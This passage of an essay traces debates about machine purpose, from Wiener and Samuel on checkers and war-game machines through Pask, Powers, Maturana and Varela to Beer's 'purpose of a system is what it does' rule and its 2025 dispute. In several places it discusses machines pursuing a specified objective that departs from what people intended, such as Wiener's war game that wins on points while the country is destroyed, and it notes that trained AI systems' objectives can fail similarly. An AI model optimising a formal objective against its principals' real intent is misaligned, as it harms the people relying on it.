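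In an interview of February 1964, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that the criterion for victory had better be what you really want "and not a formalization of what you want". Taken literally, this advice is impossible to follow, since a machine can only use a criterion that someone has formalised. His practical suggestions were more modest, and in each a person supplies the part of the purpose that the rules leave out. He wanted machines to predict what was likely to happen if people pushed the button under various circumstances, and above all to indicate when not to push it, but to leave the decision to people. For automatic translation, where nobody could write down complete rules for a good result, he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's work, as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's.

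Wiener had less faith in "failsafe" devices, which are built so that a breakdown does little harm. For example, an engineer may design a pump to empty itself when it fails instead of bursting. This works for a danger the engineer has already recognised, but the danger in the war game is one its designers have overlooked.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to show are either

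- the intentions of the programmer, "as specified in advance", or
- subsidiary intentions, which the machine derives from these by following rules that the programmer has also specified.

Samuel said that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

Samuel answers the point about learning with subsidiary intentions. He never told his program how much to value mobility, but he told it to win at checkers and wrote the procedure by which it worked out that value. If the program seems to want a mobile position, that is because of the purpose and procedure he gave it. This description is reasonable, and it covers any amount of learning as long as a person wrote the procedure.

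The choice Samuel offers between magic and the denial of human will is less convincing. The 1943 paper had already offered a third possibility, that behaviour can be both purposeful and fully determined. Samuel needed a reason to think that mechanism excludes purpose, and the passage doesn't give one.

Samuel had a stronger objection to Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Wiener wrote that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience "do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters instead of obeying them. But a Greek slave had desires of his own before any Roman bought him, which is largely why his intelligence threatened his owner. Nothing about Samuel's checkers program suggests that it wanted anything except, at most, to win at checkers. If Wiener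 meant that intelligence by itself produces desires that conflict with its owner's, he needed an argument for it, and Samuel was entitled to object.

### Two questions

Most of Wiener's article does not depend on that comparison. Wiener and Samuel were often answering different questions, even where they seem to contradict each other about what can come out of a machine. Samuel asked whether a machine has purposes of its own. Anyone who has to control the machine also needs to know whether its behaviour can depart from what people intended, which can happen even if it has no such purposes. The thermostat with its sensor on the windowsill has no will and does exactly what its wiring makes it do, yet it heats the room to 28 °C on a cold day.

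Samuel traces the machine's behaviour to the programmer's intentions as specified in advance. This wording makes it easy to miss that a specification may not express what the programmer intended.

Samuel wanted his checkers program to finish off its opponent, but it did this badly even though it followed his rules without malfunctioning. Wiener reports that the checkers machines of the time were clumsy in the end game. Their scoring worked well for most of a game, but when only a few pieces were left, the problem changed from attacking the opponent to moving into position, and the machines kept using the same strategy.

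| Case | What people intended | What they specified | What happened or would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, middle game | To win | Moves scored by weights that the program learns | The program beat Samuel with tactics he had not foreseen |
| Checkers, end game | To win | The same strategy as before | The program was slow to finish off its opponent |
| Bottle factory | To make a profit | Maximum production | The owner goes bankrupt |
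| War game | To protect the country | The most points | The machine wins on points and the country is destroyed |

The table also shows a gap in Wiener's case. Samuel wanted his program to win, even though he hadn't foreseen the moves it used to beat him, so its checkers victories show only that a machine may reach its programmer's goal by an unexpected route. For the outcome to be disastrous, the specified objective must also fail to express the programmer's intention, and the rules of checkers express it almost perfectly. Wiener himself says that there may be great doubt about how to win a game but none about whether somebody has won. Objectives in war and business can fail in this way much more easily, and engineers have since found that the objectives of trained AI systems can too.

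Samuel could reply that in every bad case the fault lies with the people who wrote the instructions, and that the remedy is to write better ones. He would be right about the fault, and in checkers the remedy is practical. Wiener himself suggests having the machine work out a separate policy for positions with few pieces. But people have to see the machine play badly before they know that it needs one. In checkers they can watch as many games as they like, using only some computer time. With a machine that controls nuclear weapons, the first failure may leave no chance to correct the instructions.

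To write better instructions, a programmer also has to know what the present ones will lead to, and knowing all of a machine's rules does not guarantee this. Wiener accepted that in one sense Samuel had built all the program's skill into it. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. Samuel could have printed out every weight and still not have known the program's next move unless he did the computer's calculation himself.

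The British mathematician I. J. Good had noticed the same weakness in a similar saying. In 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled that people at early computing conferences often remarked that a computer, breakdowns aside, "will do only what it is programmed to do". He thought this had been useful to tell beginners but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play draughts and prove simple theorems.

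One of his examples was a proof that an isosceles triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB, has equal base angles. The program compared the triangle with BOA, the same triangle read in the other direction. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, so the two triangles are congruent and the angle at A equals the angle at B. Good said some of the computers' proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of.

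The saying has two meanings. If "what it is programmed to do" means whatever follows from its instructions, the saying is true of the geometry program, the checkers program and any other program that runs correctly. If it means what the programmer had in mind, the geometry program is already a counterexample. The first meaning is hard to dispute, but people find the saying reassuring because they take it in the second sense.

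Good also suggested that we tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers don't fully understand the logic of its decision. Judgement in this sense depends on what the designers and programmers understand, so a machine can make judgements without having the will that Samuel denied it. Some people argued that machines could not be properly motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. Good replied that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel after all.

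### Handing over the decision

In *God and Golem*, Wiener described a type of engineer and manager whom he called the gadget worshipper. Such people admire machines for their speed and accuracy, but Wiener suspected that they were also motivated by "the desire to avoid the personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision". They could shift the responsibility to chance, to superiors whose policies they must not question, or to a machine that nobody fully understands but everyone presumes to be objective.

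Wiener gave examples of each. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, argued at his trial that he had followed orders. An officer may give some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to soothe their conscience the same way.

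When some of a firing squad's rifles are loaded with blanks, the prisoner dies just as surely as if every rifle held a live round. The blanks only let each member of the squad think that somebody else may have fired the fatal shot. A commander who lets a machine decide when to attack gets a similar comfort, and the machine's complexity increases it, because nobody can say exactly why it chose that moment.

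Wiener admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any given case, and he offered no evidence of how common it was. People also have good reasons to hand decisions to machines. A hospital might use one because it makes fewer mistakes than a tired doctor, and the doctor may be willing to answer for the results. The charge is therefore best understood as a warning that people can use machines as an excuse, whatever their original reason for using them.

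If Samuel is right that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions all come from people, then nobody can honestly say that the machine decided and they did not. Wiener drew much the same conclusion. He told U.S. News & World Report that machines would not declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will". He also said that if people ended up less clever than their machines and came to grief, it would be suicide, not assassination.

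But Wiener and Samuel's agreement leaves open which people should be held responsible. The programmer may not have foreseen the machine's strategy, the author of the rules may never have met the operator, and the operator may have had two seconds to object. Philosophers later called this difficulty the responsibility gap. Wiener's partial answer points to whoever chose to hand over the decision, since that person knew they were giving it up even if they couldn't know what would follow.

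### Samuel's later comments

Samuel returned to the subject two decades later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a short paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) told Masani that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review when he disagreed with Wiener so much. He called the early paper level-headed, but said that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", citing the 1960 article as an example. In one draft he added that Wiener's followers did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

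In 1949, Wiener was already warning that machines would do what we ask of them and not what we ought to have asked. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an article he drafted that year for the *New York Times*. He gave the warning in the second draft, where he also retold stories about genies in bottles. The editor turned down two drafts, and Wiener declined to combine them.

Samuel quoted a sentence from the early paper in which Wiener denied that machines threaten people through any independent will or purpose, and he thought its conclusion was still valid. Wiener had written that the danger was that machines give material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". But this also describes the war game quite well, since the machine there has no will and ruins the country by following a foolish rule. By 1981, then, Samuel accepted the war game's premise that a machine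 can do harm without a will of its own, and he differed from Wiener mainly over how much there was to fear.

Computers had spread into many fields by 1981, and Samuel judged that they had made a very large positive contribution and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. But he attributed Wiener's earlier calm to Wiener's belief that computers would always be far less complex than brains, and he reported that new chips, which promised a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, had greatly narrowed the gap. He thought Wiener would have worried much more if he had foreseen them. The good record Samuel described was that of computers built by 1981, so it is weak evidence about machines that learn their own strategies and act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

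## 1969–1980: purposes for a system and purposes in it

Wiener and Samuel argued about the people who build and instruct machines, but Gordon Pask was more interested in the people who describe them. In his 1969 paper *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences*, he distinguished the purpose *for* a system, which an observer gives it, from the purpose *in* a system, which is a goal built into it. A thermostat's owner may use it to stop the pipes freezing (a purpose for it), while the goal built into it is to keep its sensor at 12 °C (a purpose in it).

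Pask thought that nobody could model a system without a purpose for it. In a passage quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, he wrote that any theory starts with an observer who has a collection of abstract models in mind. The observer chooses one by some criterion of relevance and then identifies it with a real assembly of parts. The model may serve as a blueprint for a machine, or it may explain and predict an animal's behavior.

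Which variables are relevant depends on what the observer wants. A thermostat has a temperature, a weight, an electrical resistance and a click. A heating engineer models the temperature and the heater power, a fire inspector models the current in the wires, and a light sleeper models how often it clicks. The observer chooses these variables before making the choice that the 1943 paper left to the observer, which was to interpret some final state as the goal. The choice of variables can also hide the goal. Someone who records only the room temperature and the heater power in the windowsill house will see the room get hotter in cold weather, but cannot discover from those records that the sill stays at 20 °C.

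### The adding machine

Pask's example of a machine with no goal in it is an adding machine. If a bookkeeper keys in 17 and 25, it gives 42. If the bookkeeper meant to key in 52 instead of 25, it still gives 42 and does nothing about the mistake. Adding is the purpose for the machine, but the machine doesn't steer towards anything.

Pask found a goal only when he included the user in the system. If the bookkeeper wants two columns of a ledger to agree and they don't, the bookkeeper looks for the mistake, re-enters the figures, and keeps going until they do. The bookkeeper and the machine together keep moving towards a particular state despite errors. The 1943 paper had left a similar question open about the soldier and the gun, and Pask's approach at least requires the observer to say where the system ends before asking whether it has a goal.

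Pask also hypothesized that "any system with a purpose for it … also has a purpose in it", remarking that people don't build purposeless machines. The adding machine on its own looks like a counterexample. Pask can rescue the hypothesis by counting the user as part of the system, but anyone who has a purpose for a thing brings a goal along, so the person and the thing together will always contain one. The hypothesis then holds for a hammer and its carpenter as well as for a torpedo and its crew, and can't be used to distinguish hammers from torpedoes.

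The roulette wheel is a worse problem for von Glasersfeld. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called it a device designed for purposelessness, and he objects that its designers want it to produce random numbers and would consider it a costly failure if it didn't. He is right that there is a purpose for the wheel, but that purpose requires that the wheel have no goal in it of favouring particular numbers. A wheel that kept steering the ball towards 17 would have such a goal and would be useless to an honest casino. Observers also model things that nobody built. A harbour master may need to predict the tide to bring a ship in, even though the sea has no goal of reaching high water.

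Von Glasersfeld reads Pask in a way that avoids these difficulties. Someone who is tired of buying matches designs a cigarette lighter, and the purpose of lighting cigarettes is now in the finished lighter. Archaeologists who dug it up centuries later could find that it makes a flame and describe it as having the same purpose. On this reading the hypothesis is safe, because saying that a purpose is "in" a system means little more than that the designer succeeded. But a lighter doesn't relight itself when the wind blows it out, so its purpose is not a goal in the sense that interested the cyberneticians.

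Von Glasersfeld needs both senses to discuss the magnetic compass. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener had conceded that it seemed desirable to regard a compass needle as purposeful when it swings back to its resting position. Von Glasersfeld says that the purpose of showing north is in the compass however it works, since people designed it for that. But he thinks the compass is a misleading example of feedback. The magnetic field wholly determines where the needle comes to rest, as the wind does with a weathervane, and the compass contains no reference value to compare anything with.

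If "purpose in" keeps its stricter meaning of a goal that the system's own behaviour steers towards, the two purposes can differ in several ways.

| System | Purpose for it | Purpose in it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding machine | To give correct sums | None |
| Bookkeeper with adding machine | To keep correct accounts | To make the columns agree |
| Roulette wheel | To pick numbers at random | None |
| Thermostat in the room | To keep the room at 20 °C | To keep the sensor, and so the room, at 20 °C |
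| Thermostat on the windowsill | To keep the room at 20 °C | To keep the sill at 20 °C |

### Taciturn and language-oriented systems

Pask held that an observer cannot establish the purpose in a black box, only that the box behaves *as though* it had a goal. Suppose one box contains a thermostat and another contains a recording of last winter's heater settings. If this winter's weather is the same, both will keep their rooms at 20 °C. A lamp next to the sensor would distinguish them, because only the thermostat would turn the heating down. Someone could in principle have made a recording that allowed for the lamp, so Pask is right that watching from outside never quite proves that a system has a goal. But an engineer who has tried a lamp, an open window and an electric fire at unplanned moments has little reason to worry that the box contains a recording.

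With some systems, the observer can also use what the system says as evidence of its goal. Pask called a system *taciturn* if the observer instead has to find its goal or assert one. An autopilot is taciturn. An investigator can push the aircraft off course and watch it return, or can take the manufacturer's word for what the autopilot does, but cannot ask it. Once the observer settles on a goal, they treat it as the purpose for the system too. Anyone who knows the language of a *language-oriented* system can ask or instruct it to adopt a goal, and the system can state its goals in the same language. People are the obvious example, since a passenger can ask a human pilot where they are heading.

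This affects who is responsible for the model. An autopilot contributes nothing to the observer's account of its goal, so the observer alone is responsible for that account, including any fault mistaken for a goal. A human pilot who says "I'm making for Dublin" has supplied part of the model and can fairly be blamed if that part is false. The observer still has to decide whether to believe the pilot, since people lie about their goals and are sometimes wrong about them. It is sensible to check the statement against the aircraft's heading.

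Pask's way of handling taciturn systems also has a practical drawback. An inspector who tests the misplaced thermostat will find that its goal is to keep the sill at 20 °C. If the inspector treats this as the purpose for the thermostat, nothing seems to be wrong with it. Identifying the fault requires a separate record of what the owner wanted.

### Powers on input and output

William Powers, an American physicist and engineer, thought that much of cybernetics had gone wrong by confusing these points of view. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that engineers label a control system according to what its users want from it, and that psychologists had then applied those labels to animals and people.

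Powers's main example was a diagram from Wiener's *Cybernetics*, in which an arrow marked "input" enters on the left and one marked "output" leaves on the right. The input is the reference value, such as the number on a thermostat's dial, though a psychologist would naturally take it to be what the system senses. What the system senses comes in where the feedback path begins. Engineers draw the reference value as an input because somebody outside the system will set it, and they draw attention to the output because somebody outside wants it. Powers said that "irrelevant side effects" would be a better label for the output arrow, since whatever doesn't get back to the system's own senses matters only to an observer or user.

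He claimed that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. Cziko illustrates this with a car's cruise control in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*. When set to 65 miles an hour, it gives the engine more fuel uphill or against a headwind and less downhill. It senses only the car's speed, not the hill, the wind or a heavy trailer hitched to the car. The driver can therefore predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will burn, because the cruise control changes the fuel supply as needed to hold the speed steady.

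Powers stated this in two equations:

output = f(input)

input = g(output) + h(disturbance)

The function f describes the system, g the route by which its output affects its own input, and h the route by which everything else does. How well the system controls its input depends on the loop gain, which is the change in output per unit of input multiplied by the change in input per unit of output. With negative feedback the loop gain is negative. If its size is L, then

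share of the disturbance cancelled = L / (L + 1)

The proportional thermostat described at the start adds 1,000 watts for each degree of shortfall, and 1,000 watts keeps that house 10 degrees warmer, so L is 10. When the outdoor temperature drops by 11 degrees, the thermostat cancels ten-elevenths of the effect and the room cools by one degree, as it did before. Powers estimated that L was typically at least 30 for the practised volunteers in his experiments. A thermostat with an L of 30 would let the room cool by about a third of a degree.

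### Finding what a person controls

In one experiment, a volunteer watched four short bars of light on a screen. A computer pushed each bar up and down at random, independently of the others. The volunteer's single handle moved all four bars at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the volunteer to choose any bar and hold it steady.

He then calculated how far each bar should have moved if the handle movements were unrelated to the disturbances, and compared this with how far it did move. The chosen bar moved far less than expected, while the other three wandered. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the volunteer lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference. So he could identify the goal of a language-oriented system without asking. Covering the bar shows more than pushing things and watching them return, because it also shows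 that the person has to sense the quantity to control it.

In these experiments, the handle's position usually correlated with the unseen disturbance at better than 0.99, but with the bar the volunteer was controlling at less than 0.1. A researcher looking for the cause of the handle movements would probably dismiss the bar as irrelevant, even though the volunteer knew of the disturbance only through its effect on the bar.

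Powers found the same confusion of viewpoints in experiments with rats. A psychologist who gives a rat one food pellet for every n presses of a lever will say that the food controls the pressing. He proposed that the rat controls its rate of food, in which case

presses per minute = n × (wanted pellets − free pellets)

with both kinds of pellet counted per minute. Suppose a rat wants two pellets a minute. At 10 presses a pellet it will press 20 times a minute, and at 20 presses a pellet, 40 times. If the psychologist drops in one free pellet a minute, the 40 presses should fall to 20, and at two free pellets the rat should stop. Powers says that this agrees with what experimenters had observed, at least short of schedules so demanding that the effort itself becomes a disturbance. The psychologist's purpose was to get the lever pressed, and the equation shows how little that need have to do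 with the rat's.

### The windowsill again

For a control system to be useful, Powers wrote, its input must depend strictly on the effect that the user wants controlled, and the designer must protect that input from every other influence. This describes exactly what the installer of the misplaced thermostat failed to do. On the sill, the weather affects the sensor directly:

sill = (11/15 × room) + (4/15 × outdoors)

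When it gets 11 degrees colder outside, the sensor on the sill would cool by 2.9 degrees if the room's temperature stayed the same. The thermostat compensates by warming the room by 4 degrees, which warms the sensor by 2.9. The owner thinks the device controls the room's temperature, but it controls the sensor's temperature and warms the room only as a means of doing so.

In a properly installed unit the sensor and the room are at the same temperature, so it does no harm to call the device a room thermostat. When the sensor is on the sill, the name is misleading because the device controls the temperature of the sill, not the room. The records would also be misleading. The heater gives 1,500 watts when it is 9 °C outside and 3,000 when it is −2 °C, while the sill stays at 20 °C. An inspector who looked for whatever varied with the heater would pick the weather and might assume there was an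 outdoor sensor, when the controlled quantity is the sill temperature, which hardly changes.

The overheated room is part of the loop, because the heater affects the sensor through it, so calling it an "irrelevant side effect" would go too far. The fuel bill is a side effect in Powers's sense, but it is probably not irrelevant to the owner who has to pay it. Powers's terminology is useful for predicting what a device will do next, but it was never meant for deciding what the device ought to do.

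### Where the reference value comes from

The one great difference Powers saw between machines and organisms was that people set a machine's reference value from outside, while an organism sets its own through internal processes. He was willing to call such an internal value a purpose. As Cziko points out in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a cruise control has buttons for "accelerate" and "coast", but a driver does not. A passenger can ask the driver to slow down, but the driver may speed up out of annoyance.

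The same difference caused trouble in the laboratory. An experimenter asks someone to keep a pointer on a mark and records any gap as error. But a pilot who wants to lose height may deliberately hold the instrument's horizon above its centre mark. Powers observed that if a volunteer similarly keeps the pointer off the mark on purpose, the experimenter can only stop and persuade them to choose a different target.

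However, whether outsiders can alter a system's goal is a separate question from whether the system produced that goal. A manufacturer could seal a thermostat at 20 °C and leave the dial off. Nobody in the building could then change its reference value, but that value would still have come from the factory. Conversely, an infection can cause a fever by raising the temperature that a person's body maintains, but we would hardly say that the goal belongs to the bacteria.

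The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela doubted that purpose was in the system in either case. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) they described a living thing as autopoietic, or self-producing, meaning that it is a network of processes that keeps making its own components. A cell makes the enzymes that make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Maturana and Varela held that this organisation contains no purposes. An observer who can see both the cell and its surroundings, and who knows what usually happens next, may say that the cell takes in sugar in order to get energy. This description is useful, but the purpose is part of the description and not of the cell. They said the same of man-made machines, whose purposes are part of how people describe their use.

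They have a point against anyone who treats a purpose as an extra ingredient. A complete list of the molecules in a cell and what each does to the others would have no entry for purpose. But a complete list of the atoms in a thermostat would have no entry for "sensor" either, and we don't conclude that the sensor exists only in the observer's description. The word "goal" is ours, but the sill returns to 20 °C after somebody warms it with a lamp whether or not an observer describes that as a goal.

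Von Glasersfeld raises a different difficulty with Maturana's 1970 remark that a living system's organisation "repeats only that which works". In evolution, he says, "works" can mean "survives", and only outside observers are tempted to call the process inductive, as if it drew lessons from past cases. But a toddler who has touched a hot stove and avoids it afterwards is sorting actions into those that work and those that don't. Something in the toddler has to prefer not being burnt. If so, at least some of our standards for successful behaviour are in the organism and not just in our account of it.

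### Norms of a system's own

Varela himself later came closer to this view. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites his 2002 paper with Andreas Weber for the idea that the parts of an organism make sense through their contribution to maintaining the whole. López-Díaz and Gershenson's own theory builds on that idea and separates norms that a system generates for itself from goals that an observer, designer or user assigns to it.

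A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep to a stable pattern, they write, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. They therefore think that accounts like Ashby's, which start from keeping certain variables within limits, are too broad. A system has norms of its own if it makes and repairs the things that constrain its processes. A cell replaces its enzymes as they wear out, and if it stops doing so it falls apart. It succeeds if it continues to exist and fails if it doesn't, a standard nobody had to choose. A thermostat doesn't make its sensor, wiring or dial, and it doesn't replace the sensor if it corrodes, so the failure matters to the owner rather than to the thermostat.

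This is close to Jonas's argument from need, but López-Díaz and Gershenson replace hunger and fear with a condition that a biologist could check, which is whether the system regenerates the parts that constrain its processes. A synthetic system that rebuilt its own constraints could in principle have norms too, and they say that the origin of a system's ends is not enough by itself to separate every organism from every possible machine. A virus on its own fails the test because it depends on a host to make its parts. The robot that drives to a socket when its battery runs low would also fail, unless it could make its own batteries, motors and the parts that detect a low battery.

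They also use "goal-directedness" more narrowly than cyberneticians did, to mean the way a self-maintaining system preserves the conditions it needs to survive. By that definition, the thermostat has only the goal assigned to it. This usage is reasonable for biologists who want to know what is special about cells, but it is less helpful to engineers, because a torpedo is equally hard to dodge whether its goal is assigned or its own.

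The thermostat on the windowsill does not fit very well on either side of their division. It did not generate the goal of keeping the sill at 20 °C, because it generates no goals, and nobody assigned it that goal. The owner chose 20 °C for the room, the designers left the choice to the owner, and the installer only needed somewhere to put the sensor. López-Díaz and Gershenson could say that the goal is merely apparent and comes from whoever describes the device, but the thermostat was overheating the house before anyone had worked out what it was doing. A machine can acquire a goal by accident, and asking its makers or studying how it maintains itself will not then reveal that goal.

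## 1970s–2025: the rule that a system's purpose is what it does

Pask's observer has to find or assert the goal of any system that can't state one. But organisations state their goals in charters and annual reports. The British management consultant Stafford Beer thought these statements made organisations harder to understand, because managers tended to believe them. His rule was that the purpose of a system is what it does.

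### Where Beer used it

Beer used the rule in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. Introducing the opening chapter, he treats the word "system" as a tool for thinking rather than a term to define, and promises mental exercises to loosen rigid attitudes. The book's examples of purpose resemble such exercises. Beer's car maker moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that another part would fail before his garage had finished the last repair. The company may have wanted to minimise the capital tied up in parts, but to Beer, as a customer, this was a system for not supplying them. Because he lived forty miles from a main-line station, he also concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by train. He admitted that such conclusions might be absurd. They supported his view, close to Pask's, that an observer imputes a purpose to a system.

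In *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985), Beer added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. He explained why most clearly in an October 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, Spain, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). He said that the rule "stands for bald fact" and that facts are a better starting point than moral judgements, ignorance of the circumstances or assumptions about good intentions.

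Bill Livingstone coined the acronym POSIWID after hearing Beer use the full phrase, which he found ungainly, in a speech in Orlando in 1986. Livingstone says, in a recollection Veryard quotes on a blog about the rule, that he gave Beer a pen engraved with the acronym in 1993 and that Beer "sort of chuckled".

### Managing what an organisation does

Beer spent thirty years on the viable system model, a theory of how an organism or organisation stays capable of independent existence. In *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989), he says he built the model from interlocking versions of Ashby's homeostat. Every viable system has five subsystems. It also contains other viable systems and sits inside a larger one, as an army company contains platoons and belongs to a battalion.

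The model relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable states. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

fewest possible kinds of outcome = kinds of disturbance / kinds of response

A benefits office that meets 12 kinds of family circumstance with 3 kinds of decision will produce at least 4 kinds of outcome, so it cannot give every family the one right result. Beer thought that managers broke this law, the law of requisite variety, all the time. He wrote that the police lacked the variety to suppress crime and that the tax laws lacked enough to stop evasion. Both explanations account for persistent failure without assuming that anybody wants it.

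Beer's largest project was Cybersyn, in Chile, where from 1971 to 1973 he helped Salvador Allende's government manage the industries it had nationalised. Factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, so that managers could respond to current output instead of reading about it months later. By Beer's own figure, given in a talk published as *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, 75% of the "social economy" was in the system within two years, across 11 levels of organisation. He says his critics thought this impossible. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

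Beer often told a story from Chile about the fifth subsystem, which settles an organisation's identity. He had assumed that in a nation this was the president, but Allende told him it was the people. Beer considered this an outstanding example of observers imputing purposes that are probably their own. He added that the worst confusion of his career concerned the question of a health system's purpose, which had as many answers as there were interests involved. This is hard to reconcile with a rule about *the* purpose of a system, unless the rule is only a guide to where observers should start looking.

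### The dispute of 2025

In April 2025 the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized the rule in a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, called *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. If the rule were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He added that since every war with a winner has a loser, the purpose of half the armies in such wars would be to lose.

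Many readers replied that he had misunderstood the rule, but they disagreed about what it meant. Alexander counted nine interpretations in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, his answer to them. (He also dated the phrase to 2001, some twenty years too late.) Most of what people have wanted from the rule falls under three readings:

- **Method:** an inquiry into a system should begin with its results.
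- **Definition:** a system's purpose simply is its result.
- **Accusation:** the people in charge want the result.

That April, Nelhage, who writes about software, similarly distinguished between the rule as a method and the rule as an accusation, and thought that people who meant different things by it were misunderstanding one another.

Two cases help to separate the readings. The first is Alexander's hospital, which we can suppose treats 900 patients a year and cures 600. The second is an imaginary automated benefits system that receives 1,000 valid claims a month and rejects 200 of them, nearly always because a tax database holds an old address for the claimant. The department that runs it says the system's purpose is to pay everyone who is entitled.

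### The rule as a method

An investigator who begins with results will ask which 300 patients the hospital didn't cure. Perhaps most of them arrived with cancers that had already spread. In the benefits system, sorting the rejected claims turns up the addresses, which the department's statement of purpose would never have led anyone to. In Nelhage's debugging example, an engineer asks whether a component really logs each message or is only supposed to. In *POSIWID*, Manning similarly advises designers of public services to watch the existing service before they trust the purpose they write down at the start of a project, because that is only the purpose they intend.

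This reading holds in both cases, but the investigator can't tell from the results alone which results to examine or which ones are failures. The bus system moves passengers, emits carbon dioxide and crushes ants, so the investigator has to choose which of these effects to look at. The records show that the department rejected 200 people who met the legal conditions, but those rejections count as errors only because the department was supposed to pay those people.

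Permanently ignoring stated intentions would also waste evidence. Alexander's example is Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who knows that it is trying to keep them out can predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages, but it is hard to predict much about the service without considering that purpose. This is a good objection to Beer's 1985 remark, because naming a purpose that the system constantly fails to achieve plainly has some use here.

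Veryard also uses the method in reverse. When a pattern of behaviour has no explanation, he suggests looking for a system whose purpose the pattern would reveal. This can produce useful hypotheses, but the system may not exist. In Alexander's account of homelessness in San Francisco, some groups try to build shelters while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it claims to do, and together they prolong homelessness. Anyone who treats them as one system with one purpose will misunderstand both.

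### The rule as a definition

Livingstone took the rule as a definition and reported that he had never met a counterexample. None is possible, because if "purpose" means "result", no system can fail at its purpose. By this definition, the hospital's purpose is to cure 600 patients this year, and if it cures 630 next year, its purpose will have changed. The benefits system is also working perfectly by this definition, whatever its results. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, comes close to this view when he says that "the machine is never broken", although he offers it as a useful starting assumption.

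This definition removes the distinction between what a system does and what it should do. The programmer who repairs the address check needs that distinction to say what was wrong. One of Alexander's commenters defended the rule by saying that rapid change may be the civil service's goal, while its purpose is the caution that it rewards. Alexander replied that "goal" and "purpose" mean the same thing in ordinary English, so the commenter had kept the old distinction and only changed the words for it.

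Another commenter, Joost de Wit, argued that a hospital is designed to cure 66% of its patients, since one with more money, doctors and approved drugs would look quite different. These limits help explain the figure, but Alexander asks what would happen if the hospital were on course to cure 70% and somebody proposed getting a good doctor to start drinking again to bring the rate back to 66%. The managers would fire that person, as we would expect if the hospital's purpose were to cure as many patients as its budget allows rather than 66% of them. The definition therefore fails for the hospital, and it works for the benefits system only if nothing the system does can be called a fault.

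### The rule as an accusation

The accusation against the hospital is false in any ordinary case, because cancer is hard to cure and the staff would gladly adopt a cheap treatment that saved another 50 people. We can't yet tell whether the accusation against the benefits system is true. Two hundred rejections a month are consistent with the department not knowing about the addresses, but also with it knowing and liking the savings.

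Alexander objected mainly to this use of the rule. In the examples he found on X, people usually picked the result they hated most and claimed that somebody had planned it. He noted that the purpose of the same criminal justice system could then be to oppress black people or to let criminals go free, depending on the critic. Nelhage was more sympathetic and thought that a persistent pattern could be evidence of hidden intent if people weighed it against everything else they knew.

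The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a test in the comments, which was to ask whether the system would happily switch if it could do the good without the bad. The hospital would. Alexander liked the test but noted that people within an organization may answer differently. A charity's donors and junior staff might happily stop paying the chief executive a high salary, while the chief executive would not, so the test gives no clear answer for the charity as a whole. Similarly, the benefits department's caseworkers may hate the rejections while its finance director welcomes them. The accusation can be true, but whoever makes it has to say which people it is about.

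### Regular results and corrected errors

If Beer's rule is taken as a definition, the purpose of a clock is to go round. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) denied that a clock has a goal and reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that corrects its errors. In Alexander's story about the drinking doctor, the test for such correction is whether the hospital would act to undo a departure from 66%.

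We can test the benefits system in the same way. Suppose the department pays £500 on each of the 800 valid claims it accepts a month, or £400,000 in total. The address check may be the only cause of the rejections, or officials may be holding spending at £400,000 by adding or dropping checks whenever the total moves. In an ordinary month the figures are the same either way.

| Month | If only the address check matters | If officials hold spending at £400,000 |
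|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month, 1,000 valid claims | 800 paid, 200 rejected | 800 paid, 200 rejected |
| 1,250 valid claims | 1,000 paid, 250 rejected | 800 paid, 450 rejected |
| 1,000 valid claims, address check repaired | 980 paid, 20 rejected | 800 paid, 200 rejected |

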